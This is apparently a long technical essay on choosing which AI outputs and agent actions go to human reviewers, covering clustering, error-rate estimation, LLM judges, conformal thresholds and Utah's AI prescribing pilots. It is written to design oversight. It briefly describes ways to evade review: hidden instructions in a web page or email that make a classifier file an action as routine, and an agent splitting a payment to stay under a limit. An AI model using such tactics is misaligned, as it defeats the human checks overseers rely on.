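An organisation that doesn't know what people use its system for can derive categories from their conversations. Clio first uses a model to summarise some aspect of each conversation, such as its topic. It then converts the summaries into numbers, so that similar summaries get similar numbers, and uses a standard algorithm, k-means, to group them into clusters. A model names the clusters and arranges them in a hierarchy, with a few dozen broad headings at the top and thousands of narrower topics below.

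To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. Clio reconstructed the broad categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so a company the size of the example insurer could afford to do it weekly.

Clustering also showed where Anthropic's per-item classifiers were unreliable. Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared the average rating in each cluster with the share of conversations the classifiers had flagged. The two generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the classifiers often flagged harmless requests for help with a CV, perhaps because CVs contain so much personal information, and often missed translations of sexually explicit material. In a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes, they flagged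 31% of conversations. The researchers treated the Claude model's ratings as correct, so errors in those ratings may explain some of the discrepancies.

Grouping can also uncover problems that scoring conversations one at a time would miss. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated operation, and Anthropic removed them.

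Clusters have drawbacks as a way to choose what to review. K-means groups conversations by topic, not by risk, so a question about a drug's price may end up in the same cluster as one about a fatal dose. Rare topics may be put in clusters where they don't belong, and a broad label can hide an important subtopic. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. Its privacy protections also make small categories harder to see. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information might leak from Clio, notes that the system removes clusters with few chats, for example fewer than 50. Anthropic turns this filter off for safety investigations and restricts who can see the results.

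Anthropic doesn't take automated enforcement action on the basis of clusters alone. Sending an answer to a reviewer is a much milder step than banning an account, but it is probably still best to have people settle the final list of categories, using clusters as suggestions. The list should then stay fixed for a while, because earlier error rates no longer apply if the boundaries move every time someone runs the algorithm.

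### Approval by type of action

For AI agents, the categories are usually types of action. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* that agents be allowed to read data without approval and that one reviewer approve low-risk changes. It recommends stricter approval, sometimes from several people, for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. It warns that requiring approval for everything tires reviewers, who then approve requests without really checking them.

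Type of action does well on most of the tests for a good category. Software can identify which function an agent is calling before the call takes effect, without relying on the agent's description of its plan. But a function's name can be a poor guide to what it does. An agent with command-line access can delete files through the same function it uses to list them. Reading can also cause harm if the agent can later repeat a confidential record in a message that needs no approval. AWS therefore recommends classifying actions by the resource they affect as well as by type, and considering signals such as frequency and recent anomalies. Frequency matters because an agent could split one large payment into many small ones that each fall below a limit.

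Some systems let a reviewer approve a pattern of action once, after which similar actions go ahead without asking. This saves time on routine work but creates a category that nobody reviews. AWS advises limiting each such approval to a specific command, set of parameters or resource, and never approving all future actions of a type. For example, a reviewer could reasonably approve the deletion of one temporary folder, but approving all deletions would remove human oversight from the actions that most need it.

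### Categories that are too coarse or too fine

A coarse category hides differences in risk. Suppose that 500 of the insurer's 2,000 medication answers concern doses and drug interactions, and that these contain 60 of the 80 medication errors, with a severity of 260 each. The other 1,500 answers, about matters such as how to store a medicine, contain 20 errors with a severity of 20 each. The total harm is still 16,000 units, but the context risk is 31.2 for the answers about doses and interactions and only 0.27 for the others, which is below the 1.0 for answers about insurance coverage.

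If the insurer splits the category, it can review all 500 dose answers and use the rest of its 4,000 checks for coverage answers. With reviewers catching 70% of errors, this averts 13,370 units of harm instead of 12,600. The gain is only 6% because the original rule already sent every medication answer to a person. If the insurer could check only 1,000 answers, the split would about double the harm averted, from 5,600 units when checking medication answers at random to 11,270 when checking all 500 dose answers and 500 coverage answers.

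Splitting categories further soon leaves too few answers in each to estimate its risk reliably. If the insurer also divided its medication answers by three types of user, five languages and whether the customer was new, it would have 30 categories with an average of 67 answers a week each. At an error rate of 4%, each would contain fewer than three errors a week on average, so a category could look dangerous in a given week just by chance. It makes sense to split a category only when there is reason to expect a difference in risk large enough to change which answers people review.

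### Outputs in the wrong category

Choosing outputs for review by category works only if they are sorted into the right categories, and that sorting can go wrong. In Yorke's experiment, GPT-4o assigned about three in ten parliamentary questions a different topic than human coders did.

Suppose the insurer's software files 200 of the 2,000 medication questions under opening hours, perhaps because it classified questions about when to take a pill as questions about when an office opens. If 4% of the answers are wrong, as in the rest of the category, the 200 answers contain eight errors with a severity of 200 each, so 1,600 units of harm bypass review. Reviewers would have averted 1,120 of those units. Using the time to check 200 more coverage answers averts only 140.

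The insurer would probably not notice the misfiled questions. The opening-hours category now contains 70,200 answers, so a random sample of 300 would include fewer than one misfiled question on average, and more than two samples in five would include none. Only about one sample in thirty would include a misfiled question with a wrong answer. The category's error rate would rise only from 0.50% to 0.51%, while its actual harm would increase more than fivefold, from 350 units a week to 1,950.

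A per-item confidence score can catch some outputs filed in the wrong category, because it doesn't depend on the category. If the assistant is unsure of an answer about a pill, a confidence threshold can send the answer to a reviewer even when the software has filed it under opening hours. A threshold that applies to every category is a useful backup for a category rule, though it won't catch mistakes the assistant is confident about.

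Another remedy is to use several independent signals and assign each output to the riskiest category that any of them indicates. For instance, the insurer could search every question for drug names. If the search found 90% of the misfiled questions, 20 would remain, with 160 units of harm. The benefit would be smaller if the search tended to fail on the same questions as the topic classifier, such as those with misspelled brand names. False alarms also use up reviewers' time. In the example, each one displaces a check on a coverage answer, so the search would be worthwhile as long as it wrongly flagged fewer than about 1.8% of genuine questions about opening hours.

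Some outputs won't fit any category, or will have signals that point to different categories. The insurer can put these in an "unknown" category and send them to reviewers until it has measured that category's risk. It shouldn't force them into the nearest category, which may well be the largest and least reviewed. Reviewers can record the correct category for each output, which shows the insurer where its classifier fails and when it needs a new category. If "unknown" grows too large to review, the insurer probably needs to revise its categories.

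Deliberate misfiling is harder to prevent. An agent may read a web page or an email that contains hidden instructions. If a language model reads the same text to assign the category, an attacker can include a sentence that causes it to classify the action as routine. AWS therefore recommends that fixed rules decide the category from facts such as the function, the resource and the type of operation. A language model can suggest a category, but fixed rules must check it.

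The insurer can't apply this advice in full, because it has to read a customer's question to know what it is about. But it can set the rules so that text can only make an answer more likely to be reviewed, never less. If the assistant used the drug database while writing an answer, the answer goes in the medication category, however the topic classifier labels the question. Someone could still waste reviewers' time by mentioning a drug in every message, but couldn't keep such an answer from review through wording alone.

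## Measuring the risk of each category

The insurer in the example knew its error rates exactly, but a real company has to estimate them by auditing a sample from each category. For a small category, the estimate can easily be half or double the true rate. Auditors can't simply reuse the answers that a confidence threshold sent to reviewers as this sample, because those answers are wrong more often than the rest.

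### Error rates and intervals

Suppose auditors find 12 errors in 300 medication answers, an error rate of 4%. Another 300 answers might contain 8 errors or 17. The insurer therefore also needs a confidence interval, which is a range around the measured rate, usually calculated at the 95% level. If auditors drew many samples and calculated a 95% interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true error rate.

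For 12 errors in a sample of 300 medication answers, the exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval for the error rate runs from 2.1% to 6.9%. If the true rate were 6.9%, a sample of 300 would contain 12 errors or fewer only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 2.1%, the sample would contain 12 or more only 2.5% of the time. With a severity of 200, the context risk of medication answers is between 4.2 and 13.8. The range is wide, but all of it is well above 1, the context risk of answers about insurance coverage, so the insurer can already tell that medication answers should come first.

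The usual textbook formula gives 1.8% to 6.2% for the same sample. It assumes that sample error rates follow a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when errors are few. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested such intervals on simulated data in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. When a sample contains no errors, the interval has zero width. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one rather than the exact interval, which is usually wider than necessary. For the medication sample, the Wilson interval is 2.3% to 6.9%, so the choice between it and the exact interval matters little.

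All three formulas assume that the answers are independent. Ten answers from one conversation about a drug provide less information than ten from different customers, so if many answers in the sample come from the same conversations, the interval will be too narrow.

### Samples without errors

If 300 answers contain no errors, the true error rate may still be above zero. When the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* answers are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* answers without an error, one can be 95% confident that the error rate is at most about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. For 300 answers the limit is 1%. At that rate, medication answers would have a context risk of 2, so even a sample of 300 with no errors would not show that they are safer than coverage answers.

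By the same reasoning, the insurer needs 149 answers without an error to show with 95% confidence that a category is safe enough, meaning that its error rate is under 2%. If one of the answers is wrong, it needs 236 in total. A safe category can easily fail this test. One with a true error rate of 1% has only a 22% chance of getting through 149 answers without an error.

Testing more categories makes it more likely that at least one passes by luck. If twenty categories all have an error rate of exactly 2%, and each test allows a 5% chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one false pass is about 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the twenty tests, which leaves 0.25% for each. Every category then needs 297 answers without an error, which raises the total from 2,980 to 5,940.

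*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) uses this correction to limit error rates in several groups of questions at once. The correction made almost no practical difference with five groups and mattered only with many. The paper leaves out groups with fewer than 30 labelled examples, which is a low minimum because 30 answers without an error are still consistent with a true error rate as high as 9.5%.

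The insurer can test fewer answers if it can guess in advance which categories are safest. *Learn then Test*, by Angelopoulos and colleagues, describes testing a list of hypotheses in a fixed order, each at the full 5% level, and stopping at the first failure. The insurer could test its categories this way with 149 answers each, starting with the category it expects to be safest. But one failure prevents it from declaring any later category safe, however good the later samples are.

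### Dividing audits among categories

Suppose the insurer can afford 1,000 audits and wants the best estimate of its total weekly harm. Sampling in proportion to volume would give 700 audits to opening hours and only 20 to medication, where most of the harm is. *TS-Neyman* (2026) gives the classical solution, which dates from 1934 and bears Jerzy Neyman's name. Each group receives samples in proportion to its size times the standard deviation within it. Here an answer does harm *S* with probability *p* and otherwise none, so the standard deviation is *S*√(*p*(1 − *p*)). If *N* is the number of answers in a category, the rule is

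audits ∝ *N* × *S* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)).

| Category | *N* × *S* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) | Audits by this rule | Audits by volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours and forms | 4,937 | 37 | 700 |
| Billing | 14,000 | 106 | 200 |
| Insurance coverage | 34,871 | 264 | 80 |
| Medication | 78,384 | 593 | 20 |

With this division, the estimated harm has a standard error of about 4,180 units, which is its typical distance from the true figure of 26,350. The standard error would be 5,510 with 250 audits in each category and 17,980 with audits in proportion to volume. An insurer that sampled by volume would need more than eighteen times as many audits to match the precision of the optimal division.

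Most of this gain comes from differences in severity. If every error did equal harm, the optimal division would reduce the variance of the estimate (the square of its standard error) by only 19% compared with sampling by volume. Experiments that estimate plain accuracy show gains of a similar size. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reports that dividing the sample by group size alone reduced the mean squared error to about 91% of its value under simple random sampling, while an approximate Neyman division reduced it to about 84%.

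The rule gives the best estimate of total harm, but the insurer may most need to know which categories to review. If two categories have almost the same context risk and reviewers have time for only one, extra audits in those two would help more than extra audits of medication, which already clearly ranks highest. Similarly, in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) found that a sampling method that estimated each AI system's accuracy better did not always pick the best system more often.

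### Why the safest category still needs audits

Neyman's rule requires the error rates that the audits are supposed to measure, so the insurer has to start with guesses. Guessing is most dangerous for categories that look safe. At an error rate of 0.5%, a sample of 37 opening-hours answers has an 83% chance of containing no errors. If the insurer then uses a rate of zero, the category gets no audits the next time, and nobody will notice if it gets worse or fills up with misfiled medication questions. Yet 37 answers without an error are still consistent with an error rate of 7.8%, or about 5,400 units of harm a week in a category this large.

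A minimum sample adds little to the standard error of the total. If the insurer reserves 150 audits for opening hours and divides the other 850 by the rule, the standard error rises by about 5%, from 4,180 to 4,380. If those 150 audits found no errors, the upper bound on harm from opening hours would be about 1,400 units a week.

Liu and colleagues tested an automatic score as the source of the guesses. They used 19 question-answering systems for which people had already judged whether the cited evidence supported each of 1,000 answers, and revealed only the judgements for the answers that each method sampled. They sorted each system's answers into ten groups by score, then compared quotas proportional to group size with quotas based on how much variation the scores predicted. The score-based quotas reduced the mean squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, by as much as 49.5%, but increased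 it by 71.7% for one system. Nearly all the scores in that system's top group were close to 1, which implied hardly any errors, so the group's quota fell from 25 audits to five, although people had found only 77% of its answers to be supported.

The insurer could instead run a small pilot audit to estimate the error rates first. But noise in the pilot can make the resulting division worse than an equal split, according to research cited in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026). A sensible compromise is to move only part of the way from the initial division towards the one based on the pilot. Liu and colleagues found that this beat purely score-based quotas for 17 of the 19 systems, but helped in only one of eight tests on data about people's preferences between answers. Reusing the pilot's labels in the final estimate also made the nominal 95% intervals too narrow, so they contained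 the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

### Partial pooling for small categories

Suppose the insurer separates out medication answers in Portuguese, and auditors find 3 errors in 30. The observed rate is 10%, but the exact interval runs from 2.1% to 26.5%. The insurer could ignore the sample and use the 4% rate for all medication answers, which is more precise but may not apply to Portuguese. Partial pooling combines the two:

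estimate = *w* × (category's own rate) + (1 − *w*) × (overall rate), where *w* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *v*).

Here *v* is the sampling variance of the category's own rate, and *τ* is the standard deviation of true error rates across similar categories. If *τ* is 2 percentage points, *τ*² is 0.0004. Using the overall rate to calculate the sampling variance gives *v* = 0.04 × 0.96 / 30 = 0.00128. The weight *w* is then 0.24 and the estimate is 5.4%. If auditors found 30 errors in 300 answers instead, *w* would be 0.76 and the estimate 8.5%, because the rate from a larger sample is more reliable.

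The insurer can estimate *τ* by checking how much more observed error rates vary between categories than sampling noise would explain. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) does this with a calculation similar to an analysis of variance. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to groups defined by several features, such as age and sex. The insurer's estimate for Portuguese medication answers could then draw on all medication answers and all Portuguese answers. The method can also use summary statistics from other customers of the same AI model, and results from even one other customer made the estimates more accurate.

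Partial pooling can understate the error rates of the high-risk categories that a risk policy is meant to find. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) explains that pooling is most likely to help when a group's own estimate is noisy and its true value is close to the centre, and most likely to hurt when the estimate is precise or the true value is far from the centre. If the true error rate for Portuguese medication answers were 10%, the pooled estimate from 30 answers would average 5.4% and would almost never reach 10%. It would still have a smaller mean squared error than the category's own rate, but relying on it could leave answers to Portuguese-speaking customers with too little review. An insurer that ranks categories by pooled rates should therefore also check each category's own interval, and audit more answers where the upper end would justify review.

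### Adding a model's judgements

A model can judge every answer cheaply, but some of its verdicts will be wrong. Suppose it catches 80% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 5% of right ones. It would then flag about 5.4% of answers on opening hours, although only 0.5% of them are wrong.

Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human labels to correct the judge. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to do this without assuming anything about how the predictions came about. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give a tuned version for yes-or-no labels:

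estimate = *h* + *λ*(*J* − *j*),

where *h* is the error rate people find in the audit sample, *j* is the share of the sample the judge flags, and *J* is the share it flags among the unaudited answers. The number *λ* determines how much the judge counts. Suppose people find 15 errors in 264 coverage answers, or 5.7%, and the judge flags 9.8% of the sample but only 8.75% of the other answers. The sample probably contains more wrong answers than usual, so the estimate should be lower than 5.7%. With *λ* at 0.43, which is about the best value here, it is 5.2%.

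The choice of *λ* matters when errors are rare. With a true error rate of 5%, the 264 human labels alone give a standard error of 1.34 percentage points. Adding the judge with *λ* at 0.43 reduces this to 1.10, the same precision auditors would get by checking about 390 answers without the judge. The original version of the method sets *λ* to 1, which here raises the standard error to 1.49, so the estimate is less precise than one from the human labels alone.

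The share of human labels that a judge saves is roughly the squared correlation between its verdicts and people's. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) derives this rule of thumb, and Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply it to comparisons of translation systems. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, considers a judge worthwhile at a squared correlation of 0.4, where using it is like having about 1.5 times as many human labels, and not worth using below 0.2. The insurer's judge has a squared correlation of 0.33 on coverage answers but only 0.06 on opening hours, where its false alarms outnumber the real errors it finds. It would therefore help least with opening hours, the category with the most answers.

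Model judgements can reduce the number of human reviews a study needs, but they cannot fully replace them. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) gives the example of a study that would need 200 human reviews without model judgements. Adding 2,000 model judgements whose squared correlation with human reviews is 0.7 would reduce that to 65, but no number of them would reduce it below 60. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels, which auditors must choose at random.

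The correction is still needed when the judge's agreement with people is high. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, tests on uncorrected scores were most likely to find false differences when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a level researchers often call almost perfect. With yes-or-no labels, higher agreement reduced this risk but did not remove it.

A simpler use of the scores may work about as well. Liu and colleagues sorted answers into ten groups by score, sampled each group in proportion to its size and averaged the human labels, weighting each group by its size. On the preference data, sampling without these groups gave a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher. Adding the best possible linear correction to the grouped sampling reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%. An insurer with few statisticians could reasonably start with grouped sampling. One with many small categories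 could combine the correction with partial pooling, as in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (Li and Ignatiadis, 2025). This method pulls each category's corrected estimate towards the judge's average for that category instead of towards one overall rate.

### Estimating severity

None of these methods measures how much harm an error does. The insurer could follow up the errors that auditors find and record how much each one harmed the customer, but a few very bad outcomes may account for most of the average. Suppose that of every 100 wrong medication answers, 80 do no harm, 19 do 200 units each and one does 16,200. The average is 200, as in the example, but a single error accounts for 81% of it. The 593 medication audits would contain about 24 errors, and nearly four times in five, none of them would be of the most harmful kind. The measured severity would then be around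 40.

This variation also changes the best way to divide the audits, because Neyman's rule as written above assumes that every error in a category does the same harm. If auditors could measure the harm of each error, the rule would assign about 92% of the audits to medication.

A panel of pharmacists and complaints staff could instead use past incidents to estimate the rare outcomes, giving a range. The insurer may not need a precise figure. At an error rate of 4%, medication ranks above coverage as long as its severity is more than 25. At 2.1%, the bottom of the interval, a severity of 48 is enough. If everyone on the panel puts severity between 100 and 1,000, their disagreement doesn't affect which category comes first.

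For public content, the number of people who see an error is a useful part of severity, and a platform can count it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to posts breaking a given rule. Each day, Pinterest samples widely seen posts with high risk scores more often than others, then gives them less weight in the estimate to correct for this. The same sample can provide separate estimates by country, post age or part of the site. But views do not measure how much each viewer is harmed, so violations of two rules may have the same share of views and differ greatly in harm.

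### Errors too rare to sample

Suppose one medication answer in a million could kill someone. At 2,000 answers a week, the insurer would expect one such answer about every ten years. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in a million, it would need three million answers without a fatal error. Collecting that many would take 29 years, even if auditors read every answer. Yet if a death counts as a million units of harm, these errors add 1 to the context risk of medication answers, which equals the entire context risk of coverage answers.

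Testers can search for such failures deliberately, but it is hard to estimate a failure rate from what they find. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that a search may turn up failures too rare to occur in use, or miss real ones because testers looked in the wrong place. The paper instead estimates how likely each test question is to produce the harmful behaviour, then uses extreme-value statistics, the mathematics of unusually large values, to project the risk at the scale of real use. This works only if the test questions resemble future ones and the pattern among the riskiest questions continues beyond those tested. An organisation therefore has to rely partly on judgement for the worst errors. It can reasonably send a category to reviewers because of the harm an error there could cause, even if no audit has found one.

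### When auditors disagree

Auditors also make mistakes, and false alarms matter most in safe categories. Suppose they miss 10% of wrong answers and mark 1% of right answers as wrong. The measured error rate for medication would be 4.6% instead of 4%, but for opening hours it would be 1.4% instead of 0.5%, nearly three times too high. If the insurer knows how often its auditors make each kind of mistake, it can correct the rate with the Rogan–Gladen formula:

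true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (share of errors caught − false alarm rate).

For opening hours this gives (1.445% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 0.5%. When errors are rare, a small mistake in the false alarm rate can completely change the result. Rechecking every answer marked wrong may be more reliable than this correction, and it takes little work because there are few of them. Pinterest does something similar when its figures rise unexpectedly, having experts recheck the flagged posts that influenced the estimate most.

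Careful reviewers can disagree. Two pharmacists, for example, may differ over whether an answer that leaves out a rare side effect is wrong. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that variation among human labels is not necessarily noise that researchers can remove. A majority vote would hide the disagreement without settling what the insurer wants to count as an error.

Having two people label part of the sample shows how much the error rate depends on what counts as an error. If both pharmacists mark 3% of medication answers as wrong and disagree about another 2%, the error rate is between 3% and 5%, depending on the standard, and the context risk is between 6 and 10. Medication stays at the top either way, so more auditing time is probably better spent on new answers than on a third opinion. If the range did change the ranking, the insurer would need to define an error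 more clearly, and more labels under the old definition wouldn't help.

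## Turning measured risk into a routing rule

Once the insurer has estimated the risk of each category, it needs a rule for deciding which answers go to a person. More refined rules can make better use of reviewers' time, but they require more data and more assumptions.

| Rule | Data it needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tiers | An error rate and a severity for each category | People see every output in the riskiest categories |
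| Staged tiers | A running count of reviewed outputs and errors | Review becomes lighter only after a category passes a test |
| A score threshold per category | A score for each output and dozens to hundreds of labelled outputs per category | A limit on the error rate among released outputs, at a chosen confidence level |
| Learned deferral | Cases with the AI's answer, a person's answer and the correct answer | The best possible routing, but only with unlimited data |
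| Ranking by review value | Each output's probability of error, severity, catch rate and checking time | Close to the most harm averted for a given budget, if the estimates are right |

### Fixed tiers

The simplest rule puts each category in one of three tiers. People review every output in the top tier and a random share of the middle tier. The organisation releases the bottom tier without review, apart from the audit sample.

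The insurer can assign the tiers from its confidence intervals. With the costs and catch rate assumed earlier, a check is worth making when context risk is above 1. The interval for medication answers runs from 4.2 to 13.8, so reviewers should check them all. The risk for answers about billing and opening hours is far below 1, so the insurer can release them without review. Answers about insurance coverage are harder to place because their interval includes 1. If auditors find 13 errors in 264 of these answers, the Wilson interval for the error rate is 2.9% to 8.2%, which puts the context risk between 0.6 and 1.6. The middle tier suits such a category because the reviews stop some errors and narrow the interval. After checking the 2,000 medication answers, reviewers have time for a quarter of the coverage answers.

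Fixed tiers are easy to explain and check, and a model's overconfidence doesn't change which outputs they send to review. However, they treat a category with a context risk of 1.1 very differently from one at 0.9, even if the difference is only noise. A category near the cutoff could change tiers with every audit. The insurer can prevent this by moving a category only when its whole interval lies on the other side of the cutoff.

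Some organisations need a further tier for tasks that the AI may not do at all, even with review. Utah has one in its trials of AI in medicine, where the state can temporarily suspend a rule so that a company can test an AI system under supervision. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, every prescribing trial so far has excluded controlled substances, and the trials have also excluded emergency care and unstable patients. The office becomes less willing to allow a test as the potential harm from a wrong answer becomes more serious or harder to undo.

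### Staged tiers in Utah's prescribing pilots

For the tasks it does allow, Utah starts with full review and relaxes it as evidence accumulates. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI writes new prescriptions for acne. An earlier pilot lets Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The stages of the Doctronic pilot appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025.

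| Type of review | Acne pilot | Renewal pilot, as first agreed |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor approves each prescription before it takes effect | First 100 patients | First 250 patients |
| A doctor reviews each decision afterwards | Up to the 500th patient | Next 1,000 patients |
| A doctor checks a sample | Weekly | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

In both pilots, the system must also pass difficult cases to a doctor at every stage. In the renewal pilot, these include cases with conflicting information or signs of a complication from the drug.

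By the rule of three, if 100 patients are treated without an error, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is at most about 3%. For 250 patients, the limit is 1.2%. The acne pilot can therefore leave full review on weaker evidence, although the state considers starting a treatment a greater clinical responsibility than renewing one. This is reasonable if errors in the acne pilot would be less severe. Nolla's system may treat only mild acne, with approved medicines applied to the skin, while Doctronic's list includes blood thinners, where a mistake could cause serious bleeding.

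The original renewal agreement counted patients across all of the roughly 200 drugs on its list. Suppose blood thinners made up 4% of renewals. About ten of the first 250 renewals would be for blood thinners, and even if all ten were free of errors, the error rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 26%. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the state has since changed the rule so that each group of medications leaves the first stage separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. In the example, blood thinners would stay under full review until the system had handled about 6,250 renewals in total. That is slow, but it prevents good results on common drugs from hiding poor results on rarer, more dangerous ones. The state also removed the heart drug flecainide and the headache remedy butalbital from the list.

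Besides reaching the count, a system must agree with the reviewing doctors at a set rate, and a system that misses this target cannot advance. If a company could keep trying, its system would eventually pass by luck. For example, a system with a true error rate of 3% has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 patients without an error, but about a 22% chance of doing so at least once in five attempts.

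Agreement with a doctor is also an imperfect measure of safety, since the doctor may miss the same problem as the AI. The consumer group Public Citizen argues in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that renewals cannot safely count as low-risk, because a patient's condition may have changed or laboratory tests may be overdue. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the renewal pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because the pilot was still in its first stage and a doctor was approving every renewal. This response addresses the immediate safety concern, but not the objection that the category is too broad.

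The state collects some evidence on severity. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that Doctronic had rated its system's disagreements with clinicians on a published scale of medical risk. The ratings ranged from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. Such ratings can be used to estimate harm as well as how often the system and clinicians disagree, but these came from the company under review.

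A staged rule should also specify when review becomes stricter again. Under the Doctronic agreement, no result automatically returns the system to full review. The state can modify or cancel the pilot at any time, but someone has to notice a problem and decide to act.

An organisation can use the same approach for its own categories. The insurer should keep reviewing every medication answer until it can show that the error rate is below 0.5%, the point below which a check is no longer worth its cost. Showing this would take 598 answers in a row without an error. A week's traffic has more than enough answers, but at its current error rate of 4% the assistant would practically never pass this test. A new model with a true error rate of 0.1% would pass 55% of the time.

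### A score threshold for each category

Tiers ignore differences between answers in the same category. If a score ranks those answers better than chance, the insurer can set a separate threshold for each category and release only the answers that pass it.

Salem and colleagues developed a procedure for this called hierarchical group-conditional conformal risk control. The user arranges outputs in a tree, with all outputs at the top, subjects below that, and smaller groups within each subject. The user then sets a limit on the error rate among released outputs and a confidence level. The experiments used a 10% limit and 95% confidence.

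For each group, the procedure tries 100 thresholds on labelled outputs. It counts how many outputs each threshold would release and how many of those are wrong, then calculates an exact binomial upper bound on the true error rate. It keeps the loosest threshold whose bound is within the limit. For example, if a threshold releases 100 labelled outputs and four are wrong, the upper bound is 8.9% and the threshold passes.

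With five groups, the Bonferroni correction requires each bound to hold with 99% confidence instead of 95%. The bound for four errors in 100 then rises to 11.2%, so the threshold fails, though it would still pass with three errors. In the main experiment, which had five groups, the correction reduced coverage from 58.4% to 47.8%. On a harder test with 57 subjects, where the model released fewer than 2% of its answers, leaving out the correction raised the share of trials that exceeded the limit from 0.6% to 14.0%.

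When a new output arrives, the procedure checks it against the threshold for the smallest group that contains it. If that group has no valid threshold, or the output fails it, the procedure tries the next larger group, up to the top of the tree. An output that passes no threshold is held back and can go to a person. The smaller groups release the easy outputs first, so the larger groups receive harder outputs than average. The procedure therefore sets each larger group's threshold using only the outputs that reach it.

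This fallback keeps small groups from needing full review but weakens their protection. Suppose a medication answer fails the threshold for its category but passes the one for all leftover answers. The limit on errors then applies only to the average of those leftovers, most of which may have nothing to do with medicine. For severe categories, it would be safer to send an answer that fails its category's threshold straight to a reviewer.

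Salem and colleagues tested the method on three small language models and 1,172 multiple-choice science questions. They set thresholds on half of the questions and tested them on the other half, repeating this 500 times with different splits. In one experiment, they set the thresholds on equal shares of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested them on a mix that was 50% hard and 17% easy. With a single threshold for all questions, the error rate among released answers exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B, 32% for Llama-3.1-8B and 15% for Gemma-3-4B. With a separate threshold for each difficulty level, the figures were 0%, 0% and 11%.

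The average error rate for Qwen3-4B was still 9.9%, so the new mix had used up the safety margin without pushing the rate far above the limit. The design also exaggerated the problem for this model, because the researchers had defined difficulty by the same score they used for the threshold. When they defined it by another model's score, the error rate exceeded the limit in 31% to 39% of trials across the three models with a single threshold, and in 2% to 7% with separate thresholds.

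The full procedure required much more review. When the mix of questions didn't change, it reduced coverage from 84.9% to 47.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 69.5% to 47.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. People would have had to handle 52% of Qwen3-4B's questions instead of 15%. Neither model exceeded the 10% limit in any trial, but the error rate among released answers was only about 2%, so the procedure was much stricter than the limit required.

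Most of the extra safety came from releasing fewer answers. When Salem and colleagues chose a single threshold that released the same share of answers as the full procedure, it protected the worst-off difficulty level about as well in five of six comparisons. This is weak evidence against using categories, because the difficulty levels were derived from the score and so could add little to it, unlike a category such as medication. Setting the single threshold also required knowing the right share of answers to release, which came from the full procedure.

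Even without a change in the mix of questions, an ordinary single threshold broke the limit in 9% to 11% of trials, about twice the intended 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small number of labelled questions. Choosing the loosest threshold that passes may also have contributed. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, for a related method, in which this choice pushes the true error rate above its target. The observed error rate rises and falls as a loosening threshold admits wrong and right answers, so it can dip below the limit by chance at a threshold that is too loose. To address this, Wang, Ye and colleagues start from a threshold that separate data have shown to be safe and search only a limited distance beyond it.

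A separate threshold also needs enough labelled outputs in its category. Salem and colleagues tested this by setting Llama-3.1-8B's threshold with different numbers of labelled science questions. With 25, the model could release no answers, because even 25 correct answers out of 25 are too few to show that the error rate is below 10%. Coverage was 27.7% with 50 questions, 55.9% with 100 and 70.4% with 500.

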